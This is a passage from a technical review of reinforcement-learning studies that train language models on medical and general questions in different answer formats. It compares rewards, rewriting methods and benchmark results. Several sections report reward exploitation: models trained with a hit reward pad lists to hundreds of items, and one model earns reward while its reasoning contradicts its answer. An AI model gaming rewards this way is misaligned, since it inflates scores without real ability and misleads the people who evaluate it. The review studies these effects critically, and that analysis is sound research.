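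The fault affects a quarter of every multiple-choice average. It may affect the other two formats less, because GPT-4.1 mini was supposed to keep a question only if its open version led to the answer in the key. It kept 35% of MedMCQA's questions, compared with 85% to 97% for the other exams. But some of the dropped questions may have been impossible to answer without their options.

MedQA gives the cleanest comparison between formats, since 97% of its questions remained after the conversion. The models had trained on other questions from the same exam, so MedQA tests them on new questions but not on a new kind of exam. The table gives every model's MedQA scores with reasoning prompts.

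| Training | Multiple choice | Short answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.10 | 46.80 | 54.66 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 66.93 | 50.36 | 47.85 |
| Reinforcement, lists, hit | 36.53 | 20.03 | 66.34 |
| Reinforcement, lists, reciprocal rank | 23.96 | 20.60 | 70.88 |
| Reinforcement, lists, reciprocal rank with judge | 30.09 | 30.49 | 67.32 |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 70.23 | 56.85 | 47.69 |
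| Supervised, short answers | 66.06 | 53.28 | 31.87 |
| Supervised, lists | 29.85 | 1.95 | 60.50 |

On this exam, reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores by 18 points and short-answer scores by 3.6. The short-answer gain is less than two standard errors, but short-answer scores rose on all four exams, so it probably isn't due to chance.

It may also mean more than its size suggests, because strong models score only slightly higher than weak ones on the short-answer test. With reasoning prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the untrained Qwen model by 46 points on MedQA's multiple-choice questions but by only 6 on the short-answer versions. One reason for the small gap is that the answer key gives a single answer where doctors might accept several. Taveekitworachai and colleagues re-scored one model's lists for 1,149 MedQA questions using answers that medical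 experts had approved. In 43 cases, a list that had been marked wrong contained an approved answer.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) find that supervised fine-tuning gives more stable behavior across formats than reinforcement learning, and that the instability of reinforcement learning depends strongly on the reward. These findings come from the paper's January 2026 revision. In the first version, from September 2025, they had concluded that models trained by reinforcement learning were the more robust across formats.

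The September figures already suggested this for two of the three formats. After multiple-choice training, the supervised model beat the reinforcement model on every test in the main table, by 0.3, 1.7 and 17.6 points. The 17.6-point lead, on lists, is misleading because the supervised model's lists averaged 142 items. With a reasoning prompt, they averaged 1.5 items and the score fell from 57.65% to 35.85%, below the reinforcement model's 40.06%. But the supervised model kept a small lead on the other two formats, with 41.54% and 47.56%.

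After short-answer training, the supervised model was ahead by 21 points on short answers and 48 on lists. These gaps reflect the substring reward more than reinforcement learning in general, since the supervised model had no reward to exploit.

Only the results of list training support the original claim. The three reinforcement learning models beat the supervised one on all three formats, although they too did worse on multiple-choice and short-answer questions than the untrained model given the same kind of prompt.

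The models also differed in more than their training method. The supervised models copied a larger model's reasoning, which could teach them medicine that the starting model didn't know. Their answers to multiple-choice questions averaged more than 2,300 tokens, compared with 168 to 296 for the reinforcement models. A fairer test would first train the reinforcement models on the same examples. The study included a similar test with m1, a medical model that had learned by imitation from the same Qwen starting point. Reinforcement learning on multiple choice raised m1's short-answer score from 38.97% to 41.67%, and training on lists with the hit reward raised it to 43.92%.

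### How much depends on the run

The study doesn't report repeated runs, but one of its experiments contains what amounts to a repeat. To test penalties for long lists, the team multiplied the reciprocal-rank reward by:

max(0, 1 − λ(L − 1))

Here L is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0, the factor is always 1, so the reward is the same as in the main experiment. The prompt and the starting model were the same too. The table compares the two runs.

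| | Multiple choice | Short answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 18.23 | 21.90 | 61.60 |
| Run with λ = 0 | 12.93 | 34.55 | 54.95 |

The short-answer scores differ by almost 13 points. That is larger than the spread between the three list rewards in the main table, so the table isn't enough to tell which list reward lowers short-answer scores the least. The standard error from the choice of test questions is only about 0.7 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

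Multiple-choice training was much more stable. The team ran it five times with small changes, such as leaving out the format reward or training for twice as long. Multiple-choice scores stayed between 38.95% and 39.97%, and short-answer scores between 44.59% and 46.33%. All five runs beat the untrained model on short answers by 1 to 3 points.

The training prompt also mattered. The list models didn't lose their short-answer ability when they were trained with a plain prompt instead of one asking for reasoning. Tested with plain prompts, the hit-reward model scored 44.46% on short answers and the reciprocal-rank model scored 46.21%, compared with 43.19% before training. But the hit-reward model produced lists that averaged 615 items.

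Replacing the main experiment's judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar effect. The list-trained model scored 33.11% on multiple choice instead of 20.49%, and 43.16% on short answers instead of 30.36%. These new scores are about the same as the untrained model's with a reasoning prompt. The list score hardly changed, at 59.34%. Some of this could again be variation between runs, but it means that a model can learn to write better lists without getting worse at the other two formats.

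The length penalty produced the most surprising transfer. With λ at 0.1, a second item cuts the reward by 10%, and the model's lists shrank to 1.5 items on average. Its list score fell to 36.02%, but the model scored 37.73% on multiple choice and 47.23% on short answers. With λ at 0.3, the short-answer score was 48.30%, far above the 25.22% from training on short answers directly. A list of one item is a short answer, so the penalty in effect turned list training into short-answer training with a reward that discouraged naming several diagnoses. The original short-answer training therefore probably did poorly because of its reward, not its format.

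### Other starting models

Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the training with five other models. Qwen2.5-3B is a smaller model from the same family as the original, and Qwen3-4B is from a newer generation. The other three are built on the original Qwen model: OpenThinker3, which is a general reasoning model, m1, and the 7-billion-parameter version of AlphaMed. The table gives judged scores on short answers. "Before" is the score before this training, using the better of the two prompts, and the list column gives scores after training with the hit reward.

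| Starting model | Before | After multiple choice | After short answers | After lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.35 | 46.33 | 25.22 | 19.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.19 | 36.45 | 27.60 | 39.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.22 | 46.05 | 44.97 | 48.45 |
| OpenThinker3 | 31.03 | 40.85 | 39.78 | 41.42 |
| m1 | 38.97 | 41.67 | 45.54 | 43.92 |
| AlphaMed | 24.46 | 18.64 | 38.35 | 25.38 |

List training cut the short-answer score of the model in the main experiment by more than half, but no other model lost more than a point. Multiple-choice training raised short-answer scores for three models and lowered them for the other three, so its benefit in the main experiment doesn't generalize reliably either.

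OpenThinker3 gained about 10 points on short answers whichever format it trained on. Its multiple-choice scores after training were also similar, between 33.74% and 34.60%. Because all three formats had such similar effects, the cause is probably something they share. Before training, the model's short-answer responses averaged about 4,300 tokens, and the test limit was 8,192. The training limit was only 4,096, so a longer response was likely to earn no reward. The model learned to answer in 1,100 to 1,400 tokens, so much of its improvement may come from finishing within the test limit.

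List scores rose for every model, but the hit reward inflated them. Four of the five additional models wrote lists averaging more than 770 items. Qwen3-4B's judged hit rate rose from 53.01% to 71.60%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.46%, but its mean reciprocal rank barely changed, from 40.49% to 40.60%. The additional correct answers must have been too far down the lists to be of much use.

AlphaMed is the clearest case of poor transfer. It started from the same base model as the main experiment's model and trained on almost the same multiple-choice questions. Yet with plain prompts it scored 40.51% on multiple choice, 9.46% on short answers and 19.25% on lists. A reasoning prompt raised its short-answer score to 24.46%, still far below the 43% scored by the model it started from. About a quarter of its list responses contained no readable list.

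Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that AlphaMed did worse than their own multiple-choice model because it trained for about twice as many steps and had no format reward. Their other experiments don't support either explanation by itself. Doubling the training gave 45.07% on short answers and 35.46% on lists, and removing the format reward gave 46.24% and 37.91%. The two changes might do harm only together, or another difference in training might be responsible.

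Another round of multiple-choice training with the study's own settings lowered AlphaMed's list score to 3.57%, and nearly 60% of its responses had no readable list. Its multiple-choice score rose slightly, to 42.03%, so testing only on multiple choice would have missed the decline.

### Mixing formats

If each format teaches the model a habit that can hurt its performance on the others, training on several formats at once might prevent this. The team shuffled multiple-choice and open questions together and gave each question the prompt and reward for its format. The model went through the combined set of 34,160 questions once, while the single-format models had gone through theirs twice, so the number of training steps was about the same.

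| Training | Multiple choice | Short answers | Lists | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-format result | 39.34 | 46.33 | 61.60 | |
| Multiple choice and short answers | 12.81 | 31.96 | 41.18 | 2.8 |
| Multiple choice and lists, hit | 39.70 | 46.89 | 61.52 | 10.3 |
| Multiple choice and lists, reciprocal rank | 40.01 | 47.91 | 57.34 | 4.9 |

The first row combines two models, because it takes the best reinforcement-trained model for each column. A single model trained with the hit reward on a mixture of multiple-choice and list prompts matched both of them. Training on lists alone with that reward had left the model at 19.01% on short answers. Adding multiple-choice questions raised this to 46.89%, even though the mixture contained no short-answer prompts, likely because the model was still rewarded on the multiple-choice questions for giving a single boxed answer.

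The paper concludes that mixing formats is "not particularly effective", which seems too harsh for these two mixtures. Their mean reciprocal ranks were 41.93% and 43.80%, below the 48.68% of the list model whose reward included a judge. But no mixture used that reward, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing caused the gap.

Training on a mix of multiple-choice and short-answer questions gave a multiple-choice score of 12.81%, lower than training on either format alone. The study attributes this to the short-answer reward, which few responses earned and which may have made the training signal less reliable. That can't fully explain the result, because the model scored exactly 0% on MedMCQA's 6,150 questions. A model that named options would sometimes match even a faulty answer key, so this one must have stopped giving readable answer letters on that exam.

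The multiple-choice and short-answer prompts may have been too similar. Both ask for a final answer in a box, so a model that mixes them up will box a diagnosis instead of the letter the extractor requires. Lists have their own layout, so they are harder to confuse with multiple choice. Reading a sample of the failed responses would show whether the model mixed up the two prompts. A developer who wants both formats could try giving each its own layout.

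### One format after another

Instead of mixing the formats, one can train on them in sequence. AlphaMed had already trained on multiple-choice questions, so training it further on another format gives a two-stage curriculum. The table compares AlphaMed after this further training with the original Qwen model, which skipped the first stage.

| Second stage | Start | Multiple choice | Short answers | Lists |
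|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.80 | 25.22 | 3.59 |
| Short answers | AlphaMed | 41.74 | 38.35 | 37.89 |
| Lists, hit | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.40 | 19.01 | 56.61 |
| Lists, hit | AlphaMed | 38.35 | 25.38 | 57.29 |
| Lists, reciprocal rank | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.23 | 21.90 | 61.60 |
| Lists, reciprocal rank | AlphaMed | 36.44 | 30.38 | 55.22 |

Models that started from AlphaMed kept most of its multiple-choice ability through every second stage, and their short-answer training did not collapse. When the second stage trained on lists, starting from AlphaMed helped mainly on the other formats. The list score was about the same with the hit reward and 6 points lower with the reciprocal-rank reward, but the two nominally identical runs differed by at least that much.

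Taveekitworachai and colleagues recommend training on multiple choice before lists because four of their other starting models wrote enormous lists after training with the hit reward and AlphaMed did not. This is weak evidence for that order. The original Qwen model had no multiple-choice stage, yet with the same reward and prompt it wrote lists of 5.9 items, hardly longer than AlphaMed's 4.8. m1 had learned from multiple-choice questions by imitation, but its lists reached 773 items. AlphaMed's list responses also averaged 3,419 tokens, far more than five diagnoses need, so many probably contained long, rambling text outside the list.

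Mixing did better than this sequence on all three formats. With the hit reward, the mixture scored 39.70%, 46.89% and 61.52%, against 38.35%, 25.38% and 57.29% for the sequence. Another team trained AlphaMed's first stage with different settings, and the model was already poor at short answers when the second stage began. A fairer test would start the second stage from the study's own multiple-choice model, which scored 46.33% on short answers, to see whether list training preserves that ability.

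## Rewriting questions from one format into another

Training sets in different formats usually differ in subject as well. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) compared a training set of mostly multiple-choice questions with one of mostly open questions, and training on the open set gave an average score 0.6 points higher. But all the mathematics problems were open, so mathematics made up 44% of the open set and 23% of the multiple-choice set. The gain may therefore have come from the subject rather than the format. Rewriting the same questions in another format keeps the subject fixed, although it can make a question harder or easier, and some questions can't be converted.

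### Turning multiple choice into open questions

An early prompt for this, in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), asks a language model to rewrite a medical exam question without options and supply a concise standard answer that allows precise matching. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, instead choose a rewriting method to suit the answer. Their procedure, ReVeL, works as follows:

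1. A rule picks out the questions with numerical answers. A language model sorts the rest into those with a keyword as the answer, those that need a longer answer, and those that make sense only with their options.
2. A language model rewrites each question using a prompt for its type. It moves units out of a numerical answer and into the question, and lists acceptable variants of a keyword. If a question depends on its options, it keeps them and asks whether each one is true or false.
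3. Rules check the numbers, keywords and true/false lists. A judge checks only the longer answers.

The table gives an example of each type, shortened from the paper.

| Type | Rewritten question | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Number | What are this refrigeration system's coefficient of performance and its power in kilowatts? | 4.87, 30.8 |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG |
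| Longer answer | What professional position did Goya hold when he created this work? | Court painter to the king of Spain |
| True/false list | Is each of these five statements about the car's behavior true? | True, False, False, False, False |

Liu and colleagues converted four benchmarks, three of which include images. Rules could check between 72% and 96% of the rewritten questions. On a sample of 600 responses, ReVeL's verdicts were 98.5% accurate, compared with 97.3% when GPT-4.1 mini judged everything. The difference is only about seven responses, but ReVeL also accepted fewer wrong answers (0.3% against 2.0%), and accepting wrong answers is often the more harmful error in training. ReVeL was weakest on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, where it rejected about 7% of correct answers and GPT-4.1 mini rejected none.

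### How much the options help

Before removing options, Liu and colleagues added them to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by listing the correct answer with five plausible wrong ones. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random from six options should score 40 + 60/6 = 50%. The models they tested consistently scored higher than this calculation predicts, so the options helped with more than lucky guesses. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked in which year a doctor discovered that an antibiotic also acts as a diuretic in heart failure. It answered 1937 without options but picked the correct year, 1949, from a list.

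Rewriting existing multiple-choice benchmarks had the opposite effect. The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-5 and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read images. The EMMA questions used here cover physics and chemistry, and the MME-RealWorld questions are about real-world images.

| | EMMA | MMMU | MME-RealWorld | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, multiple choice | 42.0 | 79.2 | 57.8 | 84.6 |
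| GPT-5, rewritten | 36.0 | 59.5 | 42.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, multiple choice | 28.9 | 51.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewritten | 10.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 39.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the difference as score inflation of up to 20 points. Lucky guesses account for little of it on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. If GPT-5 knew 67.6% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 70.8%, about 14 points below its actual score. Some of those 14 points probably come from recognizing an answer the model couldn't recall, or from eliminating wrong ones. Whether that counts as inflation depends on whether the model's users supply options, as a doctor does when asking which of three drugs to prescribe but not when asking for a diagnosis.

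The rewritten questions can also be harder for reasons unrelated to recall. A fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions became true/false lists, and a model presumably has to judge every statement correctly to get credit. If it judges each of ten statements correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right about 60% of the time. The original format also revealed that exactly one option was correct. Without that hint, models tended to accept too many statements, and 63% to 86% of their wrong lists, depending on the model, marked more than one statement as true.

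A further experiment kept the multiple-choice format but replaced the correct option with "none of the above". Among the questions that models then got wrong, their reasoning contradicted their choice in 47–64% of cases, compared with 12–22% for the same questions with the original options. Often the model had worked out the correct answer, failed to find it in the list, and picked a wrong option.

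### Training on the rewritten questions

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5-VL models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, either in their original form or rewritten by ReVeL. In two further runs, they added questions that were originally open-ended. The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks in both formats.

| Training questions | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, open | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open |
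|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Multiple choice and originally open | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten and originally open | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training on the rewritten questions lowered multiple-choice scores by at most a point and greatly improved open-ended scores. The paper's main reported gain, about six points, is over the untrained models. The gain over models trained on the original multiple-choice questions is 8 to 9 points, because that training lowered open-ended scores by 1.6 and 3.8 points. In the medical study, however, multiple-choice training raised short-answer scores for some starting models and lowered them for others.

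Liu and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice training reinforces shortcuts that depend on the options. That may be right, but ReVeL also rewrote the open tests, so training on its questions taught the models the layouts those tests require. The originally open questions provide a partial check, since they give practice in answering without options but not necessarily in ReVeL's layouts. Adding them to multiple-choice training left open scores only slightly above the untrained models' scores, and adding them to the rewritten questions lowered open scores by about a point. Both results would be expected if some of the gain came from learning the layouts.

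The effect should be largest on EMMA, since half of its rewritten questions are true/false lists. A model can improve on these by learning that only one statement in each list is true, without learning any chemistry. EMMA does have the largest gain, with the smaller model's open score rising from 5.7% to 18.6%. Leaving EMMA out reduces that model's average gain over the untrained version from 6.7 to 4.6 points, and the larger model's from 5.5 to 5.0. Both models still gain without EMMA, but a test with open questions written by someone else would better show how much of the gain carries over.

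### The same questions with and without options

Akter and colleagues made a simpler conversion with text questions. They removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, which made up about half of their training set, and left the rest unchanged. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on each version of the set.

| Test | Mixed formats | All open |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.18 | 74.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.81 | 54.36 |
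| GPQA-Diamond | 38.07 | 39.09 |
| AGIEval | 59.99 | 59.30 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.54 | 29.16 |
| MATH-500 | 77.00 | 76.60 |
| AMC23 | 60.00 | 65.00 |
| Average | 55.66 | 56.87 |

Akter and colleagues describe the open version as better on nearly all tasks, but it was better on four and worse on three. More than half of the 1.21-point average gain comes from a difference of two problems on AMC23, which has only 40. Without AMC23, the average gain is 0.6 points. They attribute the gain to removing lucky guesses, but the evidence for any gain is weak. The results do support the more modest conclusion, which agrees with ReVeL's, that a model trained without options can do about as well on multiple-choice tests as one trained with them.

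The layout of the answer made about as much difference as the options did. In another experiment, on mostly multiple-choice questions, one model had to give only the option's letter and another the letter and the option's text. The letter-only model averaged 54.50%, compared with 53.30% for the other, and scored higher on six of the seven tests. Akter and colleagues used exact string matching, so a model that chose the right option but changed a word of its text received no reward.

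This strict rule also limited the study to open questions with answers of up to ten words. A more tolerant verifier might have made the open version look better.

### Questions and information that conversion loses

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. Liu and colleagues estimated that only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU's validation questions would still have a single clear answer without them. The kinds they found to fail include questions that ask "which of the following", unfinished sentences that the options complete, questions that ask for an opinion, and questions with several good answers of which the options include only one. Akter and colleagues discarded questions that were incomplete without options, but don't report how many.

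*Med-R³* (2025), a method for training medical models that can look up information, uses a prompt to exclude exam questions that ask for the "least likely" option or for one that doesn't meet the conditions. Without options, "Which symptom is least likely in Graves disease?" has thousands of correct answers. But such questions test whether a doctor can rule something out, and a converted training set would contain few of them.

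ReVeL keeps many of these questions by turning them into true/false lists, but that doesn't suit all of them. If a question asks for the best treatment, several options may be acceptable, and a sensible answer would be marked wrong if the key has only one "True". The options also remain visible, so these questions aren't open-ended like short-answer questions.

Rewriting can also give away part of the answer. The original options for the Goya question placed him in exile in England, at the front as a soldier, at court, or in Rome as a student. The rewritten question is which professional position he held, so the model can rule out exile and study without using the painting. In another of ReVeL's examples, the original question was which statement about a molecule's geometry was true. The rewritten question is how its two carbon and two oxygen atoms are arranged, which reveals which atoms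 to consider.

Finally, conversion discards the distractors. Losing weak ones does no harm, but strong ones make a model distinguish between similar answers, such as two heart murmurs that can both follow a heart attack. On an open question, the model makes that comparison only if it thinks of the alternative itself. This may be why Guo and colleagues got better results on medical exams by improving the distractors than by converting the questions to open form.

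### Turning open tasks into a choice between two responses

Converting in the other direction can make an otherwise uncheckable task checkable. *Golden Goose* (2026) turned internet text into more than 700,000 multiple-choice tasks in mathematics, programming and science. Models that had stopped improving with existing training data improved again when trained on these tasks.

Creative writing is harder to convert because a request for a poem has no correct answer. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu, who listed the drawbacks of learned reward models, get around this with a method they call Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation:

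1. They start from existing preference data, in which each request comes with a preferred response and a rejected one.
2. They put the two responses in random order and ask the model which is better. The model reasons and then boxes A or B.
3. A rule gives 1 if the model chose the preferred response and 0 if it didn't.

The training set contained about 20,000 pairs of responses with recorded preferences, excluding pairs that the starting model already judged correctly more than 85% of the time. The reward is verifiable only in the sense that a program can compare the model's choice with the recorded preference. If the people or models who supplied the preferences liked long responses, training rewards the model for preferring them too. The model can't raise its reward by writing a response that exploits the verifier, since it writes only a verdict on two existing texts.

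The two-option format makes guessing easy, and a model can choose correctly after reasoning that supports the other option. In one of the paper's examples, a model compares two sets of instructions for making herbal tea and concludes that the first is better, but gives B as its boxed answer. If B was the preferred response, the model received full reward even though its reasoning favored the other one. The prompt specifies the answer format as 1 or 2 in one place and A or B in another, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

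Training only on these choices also made the model's responses much shorter. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a second objective with a weight of 0.1. In this objective, the model writes full responses to about 1,000 ordinary requests, a 5% sample of a larger collection, and a reward model scores them.

### A gain of 3.29 points

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model, using the same number of training examples and computing budget. The table gives the average score on seven tests of conversation, creative writing and following instructions. The second column shows whether the requests scored by the reward model came from the preference data or from a more varied general collection.

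| Starting model | Requests for the reward model | Before | Reward model only | Choices and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Preference data | 32.66 | 33.85 | 35.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | General | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The reported gain of 3.29 points is the difference in the second row. The average combines tests with different scales, and almost half of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. The two methods in the second row also trained on mostly different requests. When both used the requests in the preference data, the gain was 1.75 points. The gain was only 0.50 points for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the one model that had not already learned to reason at length. That model did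 worse than its baseline on three of the seven tests.

The first two rows also show how much the small reward-model component matters. The two models in the last column trained on the same choices and differed only in which requests the reward model scored. Changing that 5% sample raised the average by 5.2 points, more than the method's advantage over the baseline. Zhang and colleagues say that training on choices alone substantially improved reasoning in early experiments, but they give no scores. They also don't report a useful comparison, a run with only the 1,000 scored requests.

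They checked whether the preference data alone could explain the gain. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, reached 33.77 with the same pairs. However, that run had no reward model, so it isn't a complete control. The responses were about as long as the baseline's, so a judge's possible bias toward longer responses probably doesn't explain the result.

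### Varying the requests and the reward separately

Comparisons like this one change both what a model is asked and how its answers are rewarded. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts of one kind at a time: competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a key or from a reward model that scored the whole response without a key. Chat prompts have no key, so only the reward model could score those responses.

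The table gives accuracy on mathematics (MATH-500) and code (HumanEval), and two scores for open-ended conversation. Both conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's response to another model's. The AlpacaEval score also corrects for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Code | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
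| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

For mathematics and code, the choice of prompts and reward made little difference. Training on chat without an answer key worked about as well for MATH-500 as training on mathematics with a verifier. Training with the verifier did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, where it reached 14.3% and chat training reached 11.7%, up from 7.7%.

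At least in mathematics, these gains come mainly from better reasoning rather than better answer formatting. Yin and colleagues found that 1.8% of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Training reduced this to between 0.4% and 0.8%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. They don't report a similar analysis for code, so format could explain more of the gain there.

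Both the prompts and the reward affected how well models did in conversation. With a verifier, AlpacaEval scores reached only 30% to 35%, and a model from *General-Reasoner* trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3%. Switching to a reward model added only 4 points with mathematics prompts but 13 with questions from many subjects, perhaps because explanations of the same answer can vary more in quality on those questions. On Arena-Hard, training with the verifier still produced 71% of the improvement that chat training did.

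The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge for three of the models, all the conversation scores fell, but chat training kept a clear lead.

### Whether the two results conflict

Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in conversation require a reward model, while Zhang and colleagues present a way to extend verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks. The verifier in Yin and colleagues' experiments checks whether an answer matches a key, so it doesn't reward clear explanations or a suitable tone. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model chooses the better of two responses, which requires it to assess those qualities. Yin and colleagues didn't test that kind of training.

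Zhang and colleagues' scores are also consistent with needing a reward model, because they trained every model they report for their method with one. A small number of chat prompts might be enough. When Yin and colleagues trained on about 1,000 with a reward model, their model's AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3% to 34.8%. But they gave the reward model full weight, and their starting model had much more to learn about conversation.

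The findings come closest to conflicting when both studies combine a verifier with a reward model. Yin and colleagues used a verifier for half of the prompts and a reward model for the other half, which were chat prompts. This gave AlpacaEval scores of 43.6% and 46.5%, well below the 61.2% from using only chat prompts and a reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' main result, adding verified choices raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 10 points compared with the reward model alone. Choosing between responses may be better training for conversation than solving mathematics problems.

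The starting models might also explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' large gains came from models that already reasoned at length, whereas Yin and colleagues started from a base model and didn't use extended reasoning. Adding verified choices to the training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also lacked extended reasoning, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 48.30 to 45.47, a change in the same direction as Yin and colleagues' result. Training the same model separately on choices alone, on the reward model alone and on both would distinguish between these explanations.
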